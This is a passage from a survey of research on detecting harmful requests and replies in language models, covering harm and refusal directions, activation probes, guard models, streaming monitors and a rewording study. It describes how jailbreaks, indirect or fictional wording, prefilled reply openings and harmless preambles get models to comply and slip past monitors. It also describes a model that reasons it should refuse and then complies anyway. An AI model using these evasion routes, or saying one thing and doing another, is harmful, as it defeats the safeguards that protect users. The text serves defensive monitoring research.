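A correlation between activations and harm doesn't show that the model uses that information. To find out, Zhao and colleagues computed two directions, each as a difference of mean activations:

v_harm = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless), at the end of the instruction

v_refuse = mean(refused) − mean(answered), at the end of the whole input

Steering means adding such a vector to a model's activations as it runs. Both vectors made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, up to 94% of them with the harm direction and 100% with the refusal direction. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harm direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

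Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals can't distinguish them. The researchers added a question after each request, such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. Steering should flip the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the request seem harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

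In Qwen2, adding the harm direction to harmless requests changed the answers from "No" to "Yes", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Yes" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests mostly left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not produce "No". The pattern was similar in Llama 3, though the researchers had to reword the question because small models sometimes ignore it and answer the original request.

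This is good evidence that the harm direction does more than push the model toward refusing, since that alone would not produce "Certainly". It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm, because a vector that simply makes "No" more likely would give the same result whatever the model's judgment was. Zhao and colleagues applied the harm direction only to tokens before the added question, but they applied the refusal direction to the entire input because it had almost no effect when applied only to those earlier tokens.

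They also report that the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. That number is hard to interpret because the vectors come from different tokens, and a model might store the same property along different directions at different tokens.

In a further experiment, fine-tuning separated harm from refusal. The researchers trained a model on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The model began to answer other harmful requests too, but the harm scores computed from its activations for those requests hardly changed. A two-stage monitor is built to detect this combination of a high harm score and compliance.

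Training for an unrelated purpose can also change compliance. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-27B to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The success rate of jailbreaks rose from 49% to 87%, apparently because the model had learned to keep engaging under pressure. Developers would therefore probably need to refit the compliance predictor after fine-tuning a model, even if the training has nothing to do with safety. The harm probe might still work without refitting, if the result of Zhao and colleagues holds for other kinds of fine-tuning.

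### Latent Guard: an input classifier from the harm score

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into an input classifier called Latent Guard. It takes 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, averages each group's activations at the end of the instruction, and compares a new prompt's activations with the two averages at every layer. Latent Guard flags the prompt if the mean of s over the layers is positive, and it needs no further training.

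The table compares Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guard model, on prompts that each target model had handled wrongly. Each cell gives Llama Guard 3's accuracy, then Latent Guard's, in percent.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests that the model answered | 45.5 / 93.9 | 37.3 / 59.3 | 59.4 / 54.6 |
| Harmless requests that the model refused | 84.4 / 100 | 50.0 / 78.5 | 50.0 / 91.6 |
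| Jailbreaks that use persuasion | 0 / 41.6 | 6.8 / 65.0 | 17.8 / 75.0 |
| Jailbreaks that use a prompt template | 76.0 / 100 | 50.0 / 100 | 91.4 / 53.5 |
| Jailbreaks that add an optimized suffix | 100 / 100 | 99.2 / 91.0 | 97.8 / 100 |

All the jailbreaks in the table succeeded against the target model, so every row except the one on harmless requests measures recall on prompts the model answered. Latent Guard does better than Llama Guard 3 in most cells. Llama Guard 3 misses nearly all the persuasion jailbreaks, which rewrite a request to include reasons for granting it.

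The results on plain harmful requests also limit the paper's main claim. Latent Guard flags a prompt exactly when its harm score is positive, so its 54.6% on Qwen2 means that the activations marked as harmful only about half of the harmful requests the model answered. The figure for Llama 3 is 59.3%. So a model can comply with a request that its activations mark as harmful, but two of the three models also answered many harmful requests that their activations did not mark. Some of these misses may not be clear errors, because SORRY-Bench counts requests for things like financial advice as unsafe.

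The comparison in the top two rows favors Latent Guard because its examples included prompts of the same kind. Its harmful examples included SORRY-Bench requests that the model refused, and its harmless ones included XSTest prompts that the model answered. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, Latent Guard did worse than Llama Guard 3. The Qwen2 version caught 34.0% of unsafe messages and flagged about 20% of safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% and flagged about 7%. The Llama 2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe messages but flagged almost two-thirds of safe ones.

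On a moderation test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content. After Zhao and colleagues added examples from the test's own domain, including 50 from the sexual category, it caught 94.1%. They don't report a false-alarm rate for this test. Adding harmful examples moves the harmful average toward the new material, which could also cause harmless texts on the same subject to be flagged.

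One reason for the poor transfer may be that the direction for harm varies by category. In Qwen2, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harm directions for other categories. The equivalent figure for refusal directions is 0.89. Subtracting the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence changed the model's answer to the harm question for 100% of prompts in that category, but subtracting the one for political campaigning changed only 32%. Refusals are much the same whatever the topic, which may make them easier to detect with few examples. An input classifier needs examples from every category it is meant to cover.

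### Reading the decision to comply

The claim is better supported for harm than for compliance. A compliance predictor has to distinguish harmful prompts that the model will answer from those it will refuse, but in most datasets the model answers nearly all of the harmful prompts or refuses nearly all of them. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) avoids this problem with 70 harmful prompts, of which the model refused 41 and answered 29. It reports an AUROC of 0.727 for the best difference of means and 0.85 for a trained linear probe.

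The gap between the two scores shows that a difference of means is a poor way to find a direction for the decision. It doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the decision is spread over many directions, because a linear probe also uses a single direction, learned in training. Both scores are uncertain because there were so few prompts, but they are much lower than the near-perfect scores that probes often get for separating harmful from harmless prompts.

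Compliance is also partly undecided at the end of prefill. When a model samples tokens, identical activations can lead to a refusal on one try and an answer on the next, so a probe can at best predict how often the model complies.

Compliance can also depend on text in the reply, because some interfaces let the caller write the reply's first words. Gautam and colleagues point out that these words cannot affect the prompt's activations, since each token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. Yet on Gemma-3-27B, such openings raised compliance with harmful prompts by 52 percentage points. A compliance predictor that uses only the prompt would give the same score with or without them.

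*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines where in the prompt refusal comes from. The researchers ran a small Qwen model on pairs of prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one, at one token position and three neighboring layers at a time, and checked whether the model then refused the harmless request. Across 40 pairs, copying had a strong effect at the harmful word, starting in the early layers. The effect peaked just after that word in the middle layers, then faded. It returned at the last token, but more weakly than at its peak. Copying worked in deeper layers for later tokens.

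In the bomb example, the peak is at the question mark, the last token of the instruction. Hu and colleagues say the model constructs its refusal there, while Zhao and colleagues say the activations there represent harm. The experiments don't conflict, because steering with the harm direction also makes models refuse. Copying activations carries over everything they contain, so it doesn't show whether the refusal came from a judgment of harm or from a decision already made to refuse. It also shows only that those activations are enough to cause a refusal, and other mechanisms in the model may cause one too.

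A probe at the last token reads a weakened signal, so Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO, which scans a block of layers and all the prompt's tokens for local patterns and keeps the strongest match. They set the thresholds for SALO and a linear probe to give 10% false positives on XSTest. On Mistral-7B, the linear probe caught 32.0% of prompts from a jailbreak method called AutoDAN, while SALO caught 98.8%. The probe was nearly as good as SALO against AutoDAN on the Llama and Qwen models, so the gain depends heavily on the model. When they replaced the strongest match with an average over tokens, SALO's detection of AutoDAN on Llama fell from 100% to zero.

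SALO's detector learns to recognize harmful prompts, although its signal has "refusal" in its name. It does not predict whether the model will comply, so in a two-stage monitor it would be an input classifier. It also depends on the target model understanding the request, and Hu and colleagues warn that encoded text may not trigger the signal at all.

### What the probes may be detecting instead

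Two audits from 2026 raise the possibility that a probe can score well without detecting what its name suggests. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested whether harm probes can distinguish a harmful request, such as spreading malware, from legitimate work on the same topic, such as analyzing malware during an authorized investigation. The main test set has 70 pairs of such requests. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand. An automated judge later agreed with 94.2% of his labels.

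Like Latent Guard, the probes used a difference of means, computed from 100 AdvBench requests and 100 ordinary instructions. On a broad test of harmful and harmless requests, their AUROC was at least 0.996 for all five target models. On the 70 pairs, it fell to between 0.70 and 0.86. At thresholds meant to catch about 95% of harmful requests, the probes also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

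The same probes flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Those prompts usually share an alarming word with a harmful request but have a different subject, like the question about killing a Python process. So a good score on XSTest shows that a probe doesn't flag prompts just for containing an alarming word, but it may still be reacting to dangerous subjects. That weakens the evidence from Zhao and colleagues, whose wrongly refused harmless prompts all came from XSTest. Their "harm" direction could partly represent dangerous subjects.

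Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data erred the other way, flagging at most 21% of the legitimate requests but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on matched pairs did help, raising the AUROC to at least 0.98 for the three models that Schwarz tried. But classifiers that used only the prompt's text reached about 0.95 with the same training, and adding activations did not clearly improve them, so the training examples seem to matter more than access to the model's internals.

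As with SafeSwitch's false alarms, a compliance probe cannot correct this kind of error. If a security analyst asks for help with a piece of malware, the model will comply, so a high score from the input probe is enough to block the request.

The other audit is *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026). There, "compliance" means obeying a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data, rather than a model answering a request. The audit is relevant here for its method, which was to change the one thing a detector is supposed to use and see whether the verdict changes.

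The detectors receive a rule and a description of a case and judge whether the case breaks the rule. A probe on a small Llama model had an AUROC of 0.952 averaged over 20 areas of regulation. The AUROC was 0.955 when Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule and refitted the probe, and it was also 0.955 with a rule from an unrelated area. The probe had learned what violations tend to sound like. A guard model designed to read custom policies did little better. It correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time, but it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the behavior.

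Sadhu and colleagues then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases, arranged so that each case breaks one rule and obeys the other. The answer therefore can't be determined from the rule or the case alone. Existing probes and guards scored close to chance, and the best probe trained on this data reached an AUROC of 0.67. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.85 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task is solvable.

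A compliance predictor could have the same weakness. It might learn which topics the target model usually answers, and do well on a benchmark where topic largely determines compliance. The equivalent test would keep the content of the request the same and change whether the model complies, for instance by rewording the request or fine-tuning the model. A predictor that had learned only topics would give the same score before and after the change.

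### Separate signals and independent errors

Even if harm and compliance are fully separate signals in the model's activations, the monitor's two scores may not make independent errors. That depends on which prompts each score gets wrong, and two probes that read the same model and were trained on the same prompts may well both fail on an encoded request, for example.

Suppose a monitor flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Among prompts that the model would answer, the input classifier misses a share a and the compliance predictor misses a share b. The monitor's recall on answered prompts is then

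(1 − a)(1 − b) + c,

where c is the covariance of the two kinds of miss. It is zero if the misses are independent and positive if they tend to fall on the same prompts. With a and b both at 10%, recall is 81% for independent misses, 90% if both scores miss exactly the same prompts, and 80% if they never miss the same one. Shared misses actually help this monitor, because a prompt escapes as soon as either score is low, and a second low score makes no difference.

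A more damaging dependence is between the input classifier's misses and the target model's behavior. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes makes the harm score negative, so the rewording that gets the model to comply can also hide the request from a harm probe. Other jailbreaks mainly lower the refusal score and often leave the harm score high, in which case an input classifier has a good chance of catching the request.

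Suppose a model refuses 85% of unsafe prompts, and an input classifier catches 95% of the prompts the model refuses but only 60% of those it answers. The classifier's recall on all unsafe prompts is about 90%, which looks fine on a benchmark. Adding a perfect compliance predictor would remove every flag on prompts the model would refuse anyway, but recall on answered prompts would stay at 60%, because the monitor still needs a high input score before it flags anything.

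## Seven models, 6,000 prompts: what the first words of a reply add

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Ram Vikas Mishra and three colleagues compared seven open-weight models on the same 6,000 prompts to find out how much the choice of model matters and how much of a reply a monitor has to read before it can recognize harm.

### The corpus

Two of the models belong to Meta's Llama family, two to Alibaba's Qwen family and three to Google's Gemma family. They have between 2 and 27 billion parameters. The researchers dropped 56 replies that had no clear label, which left 41,944 pairs of prompt and reply.

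The prompts come from four public sources. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, supplied 1,224 ordinary requests. AdvBench supplied 520 plainly harmful ones. The other two sources are datasets built for detecting prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's earlier instructions. Together they supplied 2,658 injections and 1,598 harmless prompts.

A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, judged whether each reply complied with a malicious intent. It labeled 1,535 replies (3.66%) harmful. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B to 6.2% for Gemma 3 27B. Larger models were safer in the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate.

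Two annotators checked the judge's labels on 1,050 pairs, 150 from each model. The judge agreed with one annotator on 95.4% of pairs and with the other on 92.6%. Those rates look high partly because most replies are obviously safe. The totals imply that of the 163 replies the judge called harmful, one annotator agreed on 138 and the other on 94. So people might dispute 15% to 42% of the judge's harmful labels. The share in the whole corpus could differ, because the checked pairs cannot be a simple random sample. The judge labeled about 16% of them harmful, over four times the rate in the corpus.

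### Why the labels disagree on half the pairs

The source datasets label 53% of the prompts malicious. These labels match the judge's labels for the replies on only 50.46% of prompt-reply pairs, and Cohen's kappa is 0.06 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Mishra and colleagues take this as evidence that the harmfulness of a prompt is distinct from the safety of the exchange.

Whether a prompt is malicious and whether the reply is harmful are different questions, but the 50.46% agreement between the two labels is weak evidence of that. If 53% of prompts are malicious and only 3.66% of replies are harmful, at least 49.3% of pairs must combine a malicious prompt with a safe reply. Agreement therefore can't exceed 50.7%, which is close to the observed figure. These figures imply that about 97% of the harmful replies came from prompts labeled malicious. A monitor that blocked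 every prompt labeled malicious would miss very few harmful replies, but about 93% of the replies it prevented would have been safe.

Many of those safe replies answer prompts that didn't ask for anything harmful. The dataset counts a prompt injection as malicious even if it only tells the model to ignore its instructions and write a poem, and a model that writes the poem has produced nothing harmful. Injections make up 84% of the malicious prompts, and they would account for at least 82% of the disagreements even if no model ever complied with an AdvBench request.

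Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that "malicious" has two meanings in their data, but they don't report the agreement for AdvBench alone. That figure would be more useful for judging a monitor of harmful requests, because the overall agreement overstates how often such a monitor would raise redundant flags.

### One score for seven models

The differences between models are better evidence, because they depend only on the labels for replies. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful reply from at least one model. For 159 of those, exactly one model gave a harmful reply, and for 18, all seven did.

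A classifier that reads only the prompt gives it the same score whichever model will answer. For 509 prompts, at least one of the seven models gave a harmful reply. To prevent all 1,535 harmful replies, the classifier would have to flag those prompts for every model, which makes 3,563 flags. Even if it flagged no other prompts, its precision would be 43%. If it let through the 159 prompts that only one model mishandled, precision would rise to 56% and recall would fall to 90%.

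This limit applies to one classifier shared by several models. A developer can avoid it by training a separate classifier on each model's own replies, or by using a probe on the target model's activations, as SafeSwitch does.

Some of the differences may be labeling errors. If the judge wrongly marks a single reply as harmful, a prompt that every model handled safely is counted among the 159. The corpus also has only one reply per model and prompt, so it can't show whether a model would fail on a second try. Labeling errors are unlikely to explain the 43 failures shared by the three Gemma models and no other model.

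### What the reply adds

Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on prompts with their full replies. They used Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, two small classifiers for detecting attacks in prompts (DeBERTa-v3 and Prompt-Guard-2), and a small general-purpose decision model (LAYA). They then tested the classifiers on 6,998 prompt-reply pairs from 1,000 new prompts, and in one version of the test they withheld the reply. Random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.036.

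| Classifier | AUPRC, prompt alone | AUPRC, with full reply | F1, prompt alone | F1, with full reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 0.528 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 0.543 | 0.675 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 0.132 | 0.807 |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 0.536 | 0.655 |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.538 | 0.654 |

The test set contains about 249 harmful replies. With the full reply, Llama Guard 3 catches about 218 of them and wrongly flags about 73 of the 6,749 safe ones. LAYA, which has the highest AUPRC from the prompt alone, catches about 153 and wrongly flags about 167.

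The table probably overstates how much the reply adds. Mishra and colleagues trained all five classifiers on prompts paired with replies and none on prompts alone, so the test without the reply gives them a kind of input they weren't trained on. The problem is clearest for Llama Guard 3, which does barely better than chance on the prompt alone, although the other four classifiers' results show that the prompt carries a good deal of information. The classifiers' input also didn't identify which model was answering, so the results don't show how well a predictor built for one model could do from the prompt.

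The researchers then gave the same classifiers growing portions of each reply, in steps of 10%. With 30% of the reply, AUPRC reached about 85–95% of its value for the full reply. For four of the five classifiers, most of the gain came in the first 10%. Llama Guard 3's AUPRC rose from 0.05 with no reply to about 0.78 with 30%. This is consistent with the early improvement in SafeSwitch's compliance probe.

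Measuring the portion of the reply as a percentage makes the test easier than real monitoring. A monitor doesn't know how long the reply will be, so it can't know when it has seen 10%. Refusals are also often shorter than harmful replies, so a tenth of a refusal contains less text, and a classifier could use that difference to tell the two apart. Testing at fixed numbers of tokens would remove that difference.

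Mishra and colleagues propose a monitor that checks the reply at several points and stops it at the first alarm, but they never ran one from start to finish. Their figures are for single checks. A safe reply would have to pass every check, so the chance of a false alarm grows with each one.

### Monitors for unfinished replies

In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how false alarms add up when guard models run after every sentence, counting one if the guard flagged a safe reply at any point. On their own test set, StreamSafe, WildGuard and the 8-billion-parameter generative Qwen3Guard each flagged 45% of safe replies, although both had F1 scores of about 95% on finished replies. StreamSafe is unusually hard because its replies include the model's reasoning, but on four other test sets the two guards still flagged between 5% and 26% of safe replies.

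Part of the problem is that these guards learned from complete replies. To isolate this effect, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained ordinary classifiers on full replies and then applied them to the text so far, token by token. For a classifier with 7 billion parameters, macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign replies) fell from 92.8% on finished replies to 78.6% on unfinished ones. For ModernBERT, a much smaller classifier, it fell only from 96.4% to 93.2%.

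On unfinished replies, the large classifier caught 98.4% of the harmful ones but also flagged 36.8% of the benign ones. A rule that flagged every reply to a harmful prompt, including refusals, would perform almost the same on this dataset, catching 98.8% of harmful replies and flagging 37.5% of benign ones. The classifier may have been responding to the subject of the request rather than to whether the model was helping. If so, reading the reply gave it little advantage over an input classifier.

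Li and colleagues built a monitor that learns from unfinished text. Their dataset, FineHarm, has 29,000 prompt-reply pairs with a label for every word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences. The researchers then labeled the content words in those sentences, such as nouns and verbs, as harmful, and everything else as benign. This labeling is crude, since a harmful sentence contains many harmless nouns, but it worked better than two other methods they tried.

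The monitor scores each token as it arrives. During training, a second component scores the complete reply, and the training rewards a high value of

1 − r + r·t,

where r is the score for the complete reply and t is the highest score of any token. The value is lowest when r is 1 and t is 0, that is, when the monitor considers the reply harmful but no token in it harmful. This pushes the token scores to anticipate where the reply is going. After training, the researchers remove the second component, and the monitor runs on token scores alone.

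The 7-billion-parameter version reached a macro F1 of 97.5% on unfinished replies. It stopped about half the harmful replies within the first 10% of their tokens and over 80% within the first 30%, and on average it needed 18% of the tokens.

The operator can also choose how many harmful tokens must appear before the monitor stops the reply. As Li and colleagues raised this number from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98 and recall fell from 0.99 to 0.91.

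These results come from test data made the same way as the training data, and the harmful words in FineHarm are spread evenly through the replies. A real reply that starts harmlessly would take longer to catch.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* claims that its streaming version is only modestly less accurate than its generative one. Yu and colleagues tested both versions while replies were being generated. On StreamSafe, the streaming version flagged 13% of safe replies, compared with 45% for the generative version. But it caught only 37% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences, while the generative version caught 52%. On WildGuardTest, the test set published with WildGuard, the streaming version caught 53% within two sentences and the generative version 71%. Waiting longer to flag a reply may sometimes be correct, because a reply can be harmless for several sentences before it turns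 harmful.

Yu and colleagues trained their monitor, SentGuard, on replies cut off at sentence boundaries, and it checks a reply after each sentence. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. On WildGuardTest, it caught 89% within two sentences, with about the same false-alarm rate (4.5%) as the streaming Qwen3Guard (4.0%). Sentences therefore seem to be a good unit for checking, although the two monitors also differ in their training data. A company would need a false-alarm rate far below 7.4% to run SentGuard on every conversation, even if ordinary traffic sets off fewer false alarms than these test sets.

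### Probes that read the reply as it forms

An activation probe can also run on the tokens of a reply. *Hidden-State Probes as a Practical Recipe for Streaming Moderation of LLM Outputs* (Li and Xue, 2026) describes a probe trained on a middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using labels from Qwen3Guard. On the paper's own Chinese dataset, the probe stopped about 92% of unsafe replies within the first 20% of their tokens. Most of the remaining unsafe replies used disguised spellings, and their harmful content became clear only near the end.

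The probe did worse when people supplied the labels. On 1,000 English replies, it caught 35% of the unsafe ones at its normal threshold, for an F1 of 0.50. Adjusting the threshold to this dataset raised F1 to 0.795, while two versions of Qwen3Guard scored about 0.85. Li and Xue accept that their probe is the weaker classifier and recommend it because it needs little compute. They also found that it can skip every other token with almost no loss. When it read only every hundredth token, its recall fell to between 19% and 27%, because it missed short harmful passages between the tokens it read.

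Unlike a probe on the prompt, a probe on the reply can also detect the outcome of random token choices and any opening words the caller wrote for the model.

Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, argues more generally that a monitor should read the model's state after the reply has begun. Some defenses step in only when the activations look unlike those of harmless prompts, so an attack that makes the activations look harmless will get past them. This premise is true almost by definition, but it applies equally to a probe on the reply if an attacker can make those activations look harmless too. Mitra also reported experiments in favor of such probes, but has since found errors in the evaluation code and no longer considers the results supported.

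### Predicting the reply of a reasoning model

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often hundreds or thousands of tokens long, before the reply, so their first words may not show whether they will comply. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested whether a monitor can predict the reply from the reasoning.

The researchers used only harmful prompts, so their predictors estimate the chance of compliance given an unsafe prompt, which is the quantity used in the product rule. For each prompt, they cut the chain of thought after every sentence, had the model write its final reply from that point, and used an automatic judge to label the reply safe or unsafe. The probe is a linear classifier fitted to the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence, which the researchers compressed to 50 numbers.

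Up to three-quarters of the replies were unsafe, so Chan and colleagues scored each method on its F1 for detecting the safe ones. The table gives the results for s1.1-7B, a small reasoning model, on the StrongReject benchmark. Each method was given the model's whole chain of thought, which was limited to 500 tokens.

| Method | F1 on safe replies (%) |
|---|---|
| Random guessing at the right overall rate | 27.0 |
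| ModernBERT, fine-tuned on the reasoning text | 43.6 |
| Harm classifier applied to the reasoning text | 51.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano reading the reasoning text | 52.1 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 69.1 |

The text can mislead a reader. In one example, the model reasoned that a request was illegal and that it should not answer, then gave the instructions anyway. Seven graduate students did worse than the probe on a sample of 60 cases. Those who had studied 100 labeled examples did worse than the others, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

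On a reasoning model based on Llama, the activation probe had a higher F1 than the best text classifier (58.0% to 52.4%) but a lower AUPRC (54.2% to 61.1%). The probe's advantage may depend on the threshold, or on how a particular model learned to reason.

For s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 50% before any reasoning to between 75% and 80% at the end. The starting value is well above random guessing, so the prompt already contains some information about whether the model will comply, but much of the information emerges during the reasoning. By contrast, accuracy for SafeSwitch's models, which answer directly, is close to its ceiling by the end of prefill. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the chain of thought to predict reliably.

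The models used to test the probe had lost much of their ability to refuse when developers fine-tuned them on math and science problems. Many commercial reasoning models get further safety training afterward, and the probe might do better or worse on them.

### The price of waiting

A monitor that waits for part of the reply must either show the text immediately or hold it back. If it shows the text, the user may read some harmful material before the monitor stops the reply. The harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so an average stopping point of 18% corresponds to roughly 75 words, or four sentences. That might cover only the introduction to bomb-making instructions, but it could include all the harmful content in a racist tirade or a reply that reveals someone's home address.

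Holding the text back prevents this exposure but delays everyone, because the monitor hasn't yet identified which replies are harmful. If a model writes 50 tokens per second, waiting for 30% of a 550-token reply takes about three seconds, plus the time needed for the check.

Yu and colleagues' SentGuard reduces the delay by checking one sentence while the target model writes the next. The user sees each sentence only after it passes. The user has to wait for the first sentence to be written and checked, but the rest should appear at nearly normal speed as long as the guard keeps up. A harmful sentence can still reach the user if the guard misclassifies it.

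If an application hides the model's chain of thought, a monitor can also read that reasoning while the user is waiting anyway, and stop the model before it starts the reply. If the application displays the reasoning, users can again be exposed to harmful details, which a chain of thought can contain even when the final reply is a refusal.

An attacker can also adapt to a monitor that reads only the beginning of a reply. Mishra and colleagues point out that a user could ask the model to start with a harmless preamble, or to put the harmful part after a known checkpoint. Checking until the end of the reply makes this harder but creates more chances for a false alarm. For the most dangerous subjects, they suggest still blocking the prompt before the model writes anything.

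## The same request in three wordings: monitors miss what the model answers

A two-stage monitor flags a prompt only when the input classifier's score is high enough, so it depends on how well that classifier performs on prompts the target model will answer. Karne measured this by rewording 647 harmful requests to be more or less explicit and recording how the target model, Gemma-4-31B, and seven monitors responded.

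### One request, three wordings

The requests come from three public test sets: StrongREJECT (286), Aegis 2.0 (193) and HarmBench (168). The language model Claude Opus 5 produced an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each request, using the original text for whichever version it matched. All three versions ask for the same thing in the same detail. The indirect version never names the harmful goal, though a careful reader can tell what it is. The direct version names the act in neutral words. The blunt version uses charged words and states the intent or the harm.

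Two judge models scored each version from 1 to 10 for explicitness and checked whether the request had stayed the same. Karne accepted a set only if both judges found the request unchanged and the average score rose by at least two points from one version to the next. Karne dropped 67 of its 714 original requests, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rewrite. Most of those 29 were biological, so the results provide little evidence about some of the most dangerous requests. All the requests were single messages in English with no earlier conversation.

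Two people also checked 100 of the sets. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, respectively, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They put all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The indirect wording is therefore clearly different from the other two, but the difference between the direct and blunt wordings is much less certain.

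Karne turned off the model's reasoning mode and again counted a request as answered if at least one of eight replies gave harmful help. The model answered 12 requests in blunt wording, 71 in direct wording and 340 in indirect wording, about 28 times as many as in blunt wording.

To check whether the indirect versions drew answers too vague to be useful, the two annotators judged whether each of about 200 replies fulfilled the original request. One said yes for all 198 that they rated, and the other for 194 of 200. Although a company may want its assistant to help novelists, the fictional or hypothetical frame in some indirect versions did not make these replies harmless, because they still fulfilled the original request.

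### Recall on refused and answered requests

Four of the seven monitors are guard models that read only text: Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard, WildGuard, and gpt-oss-safeguard, a 120-billion-parameter model from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy before it classifies a prompt. The other three read Gemma's activations: a linear probe at the last token of the instruction, an "attention" probe that reads every token of the prompt and learns how much weight to give each, and Karne's version of Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with harmful and harmless averages. Each monitor's 1% threshold is set using ordinary prompts, which are opening messages from WildChat.

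The table gives the results for the indirect wording, where the model refused 307 requests and answered 340. The attention probe and Latent Guard figures for refused requests are derived from Karne's other numbers.

| Monitor | Recall on refused requests (%) | Recall on answered requests (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26 | 4 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55 | 26 | 2.1 |
| WildGuard | 63 | 47 | 1.4 |
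| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63 | 55 | 1.1 |
| Linear probe | 67 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Attention probe | about 70 | 22 | 3.2 |
| Latent Guard | about 67 | 24 | 2.8 |

Every monitor does worse on the unsafe requests the model answers than on those it refuses. The probes look best on refused requests but are among the worst on answered ones. A benchmark that mixed the two groups would rank the linear probe (43% overall) above Qwen3Guard (40%), although Qwen3Guard would prevent more harmful replies.

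The refused and answered requests are different requests, so the gap could reflect severity: the model may answer the milder ones while the guards flag the serious ones. In each of Karne's eight harm categories, the four guards together caught refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as answered ones. Differences between topics therefore can't explain the whole gap, but differences in severity within a topic still might. Following the same requests across wordings gives better evidence. The linear probe flags 94% of them in blunt wording, 79% in direct wording and 43% in indirect wording.

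Karne also looked at the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one. Llama Guard 3 missed 321 of them, the linear probe 270, Qwen3Guard 245, WildGuard 177 and gpt-oss-safeguard 162. Other guards seem to have the same weakness. *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper on a small guard model, lists elaborate fictional stories and indirect phrasing without harm keywords among the causes of prompts the guard misses.

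Karne repeated the test of the four text guards with a second target model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 requests in indirect wording and 27 in blunt wording. Recall was 3.4 times as high on refused requests as on answered ones for Llama Guard 3, 1.4 times for Qwen3Guard, 1.3 times for WildGuard and 1.0 times for gpt-oss-safeguard. The gap is smaller for this model than for the first, and it nearly disappears for gpt-oss-safeguard, the best guard. But gpt-oss-safeguard still missed 195 of the 470 requests that the model answered only when the wording was softer, so it is weak on indirect requests whether or not the model answers them.

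### Why AUROC hides the gap

The linear probe has a high AUROC on the indirect requests, 0.91, even though it catches only 21% of the ones the model answers. AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor limited to a 1% false-positive rate uses only the first hundredth of that range, and even zero recall there would lower the AUROC by at most 0.01.

Mixing refused and answered requests hides the gap further, because the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the two groups' AUROCs. If the probe scored 0.98 on the 307 refused requests, a score of only about 0.85 on the 340 answered ones would bring the overall AUROC to 0.91. At an AUROC of 0.85, an answered request outscores 85% of harmless prompts on average, but it has to outscore 99% of them to be caught.

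*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a paper on monitors for AI agents, avoids the problem by choosing the threshold under a false-alarm budget. The operator sets the budget α and picks the threshold t that maximizes recall R₁(t) subject to R₀(t) ≤ α, where R₀ is the false-alarm rate. Thresholds that exceed the budget then do not affect the result.

The size of Karne's gap depends on the false-positive budget. At 0.1% false positives, the linear probe caught refused requests 13.5 times as often as answered ones, and at 10% it caught them 1.4 times as often. The ratio stayed above 1 for every monitor at every budget from 0.1% to 10% where Karne could calculate it. At 0.1%, Qwen3Guard and the attention probe caught no answered requests.

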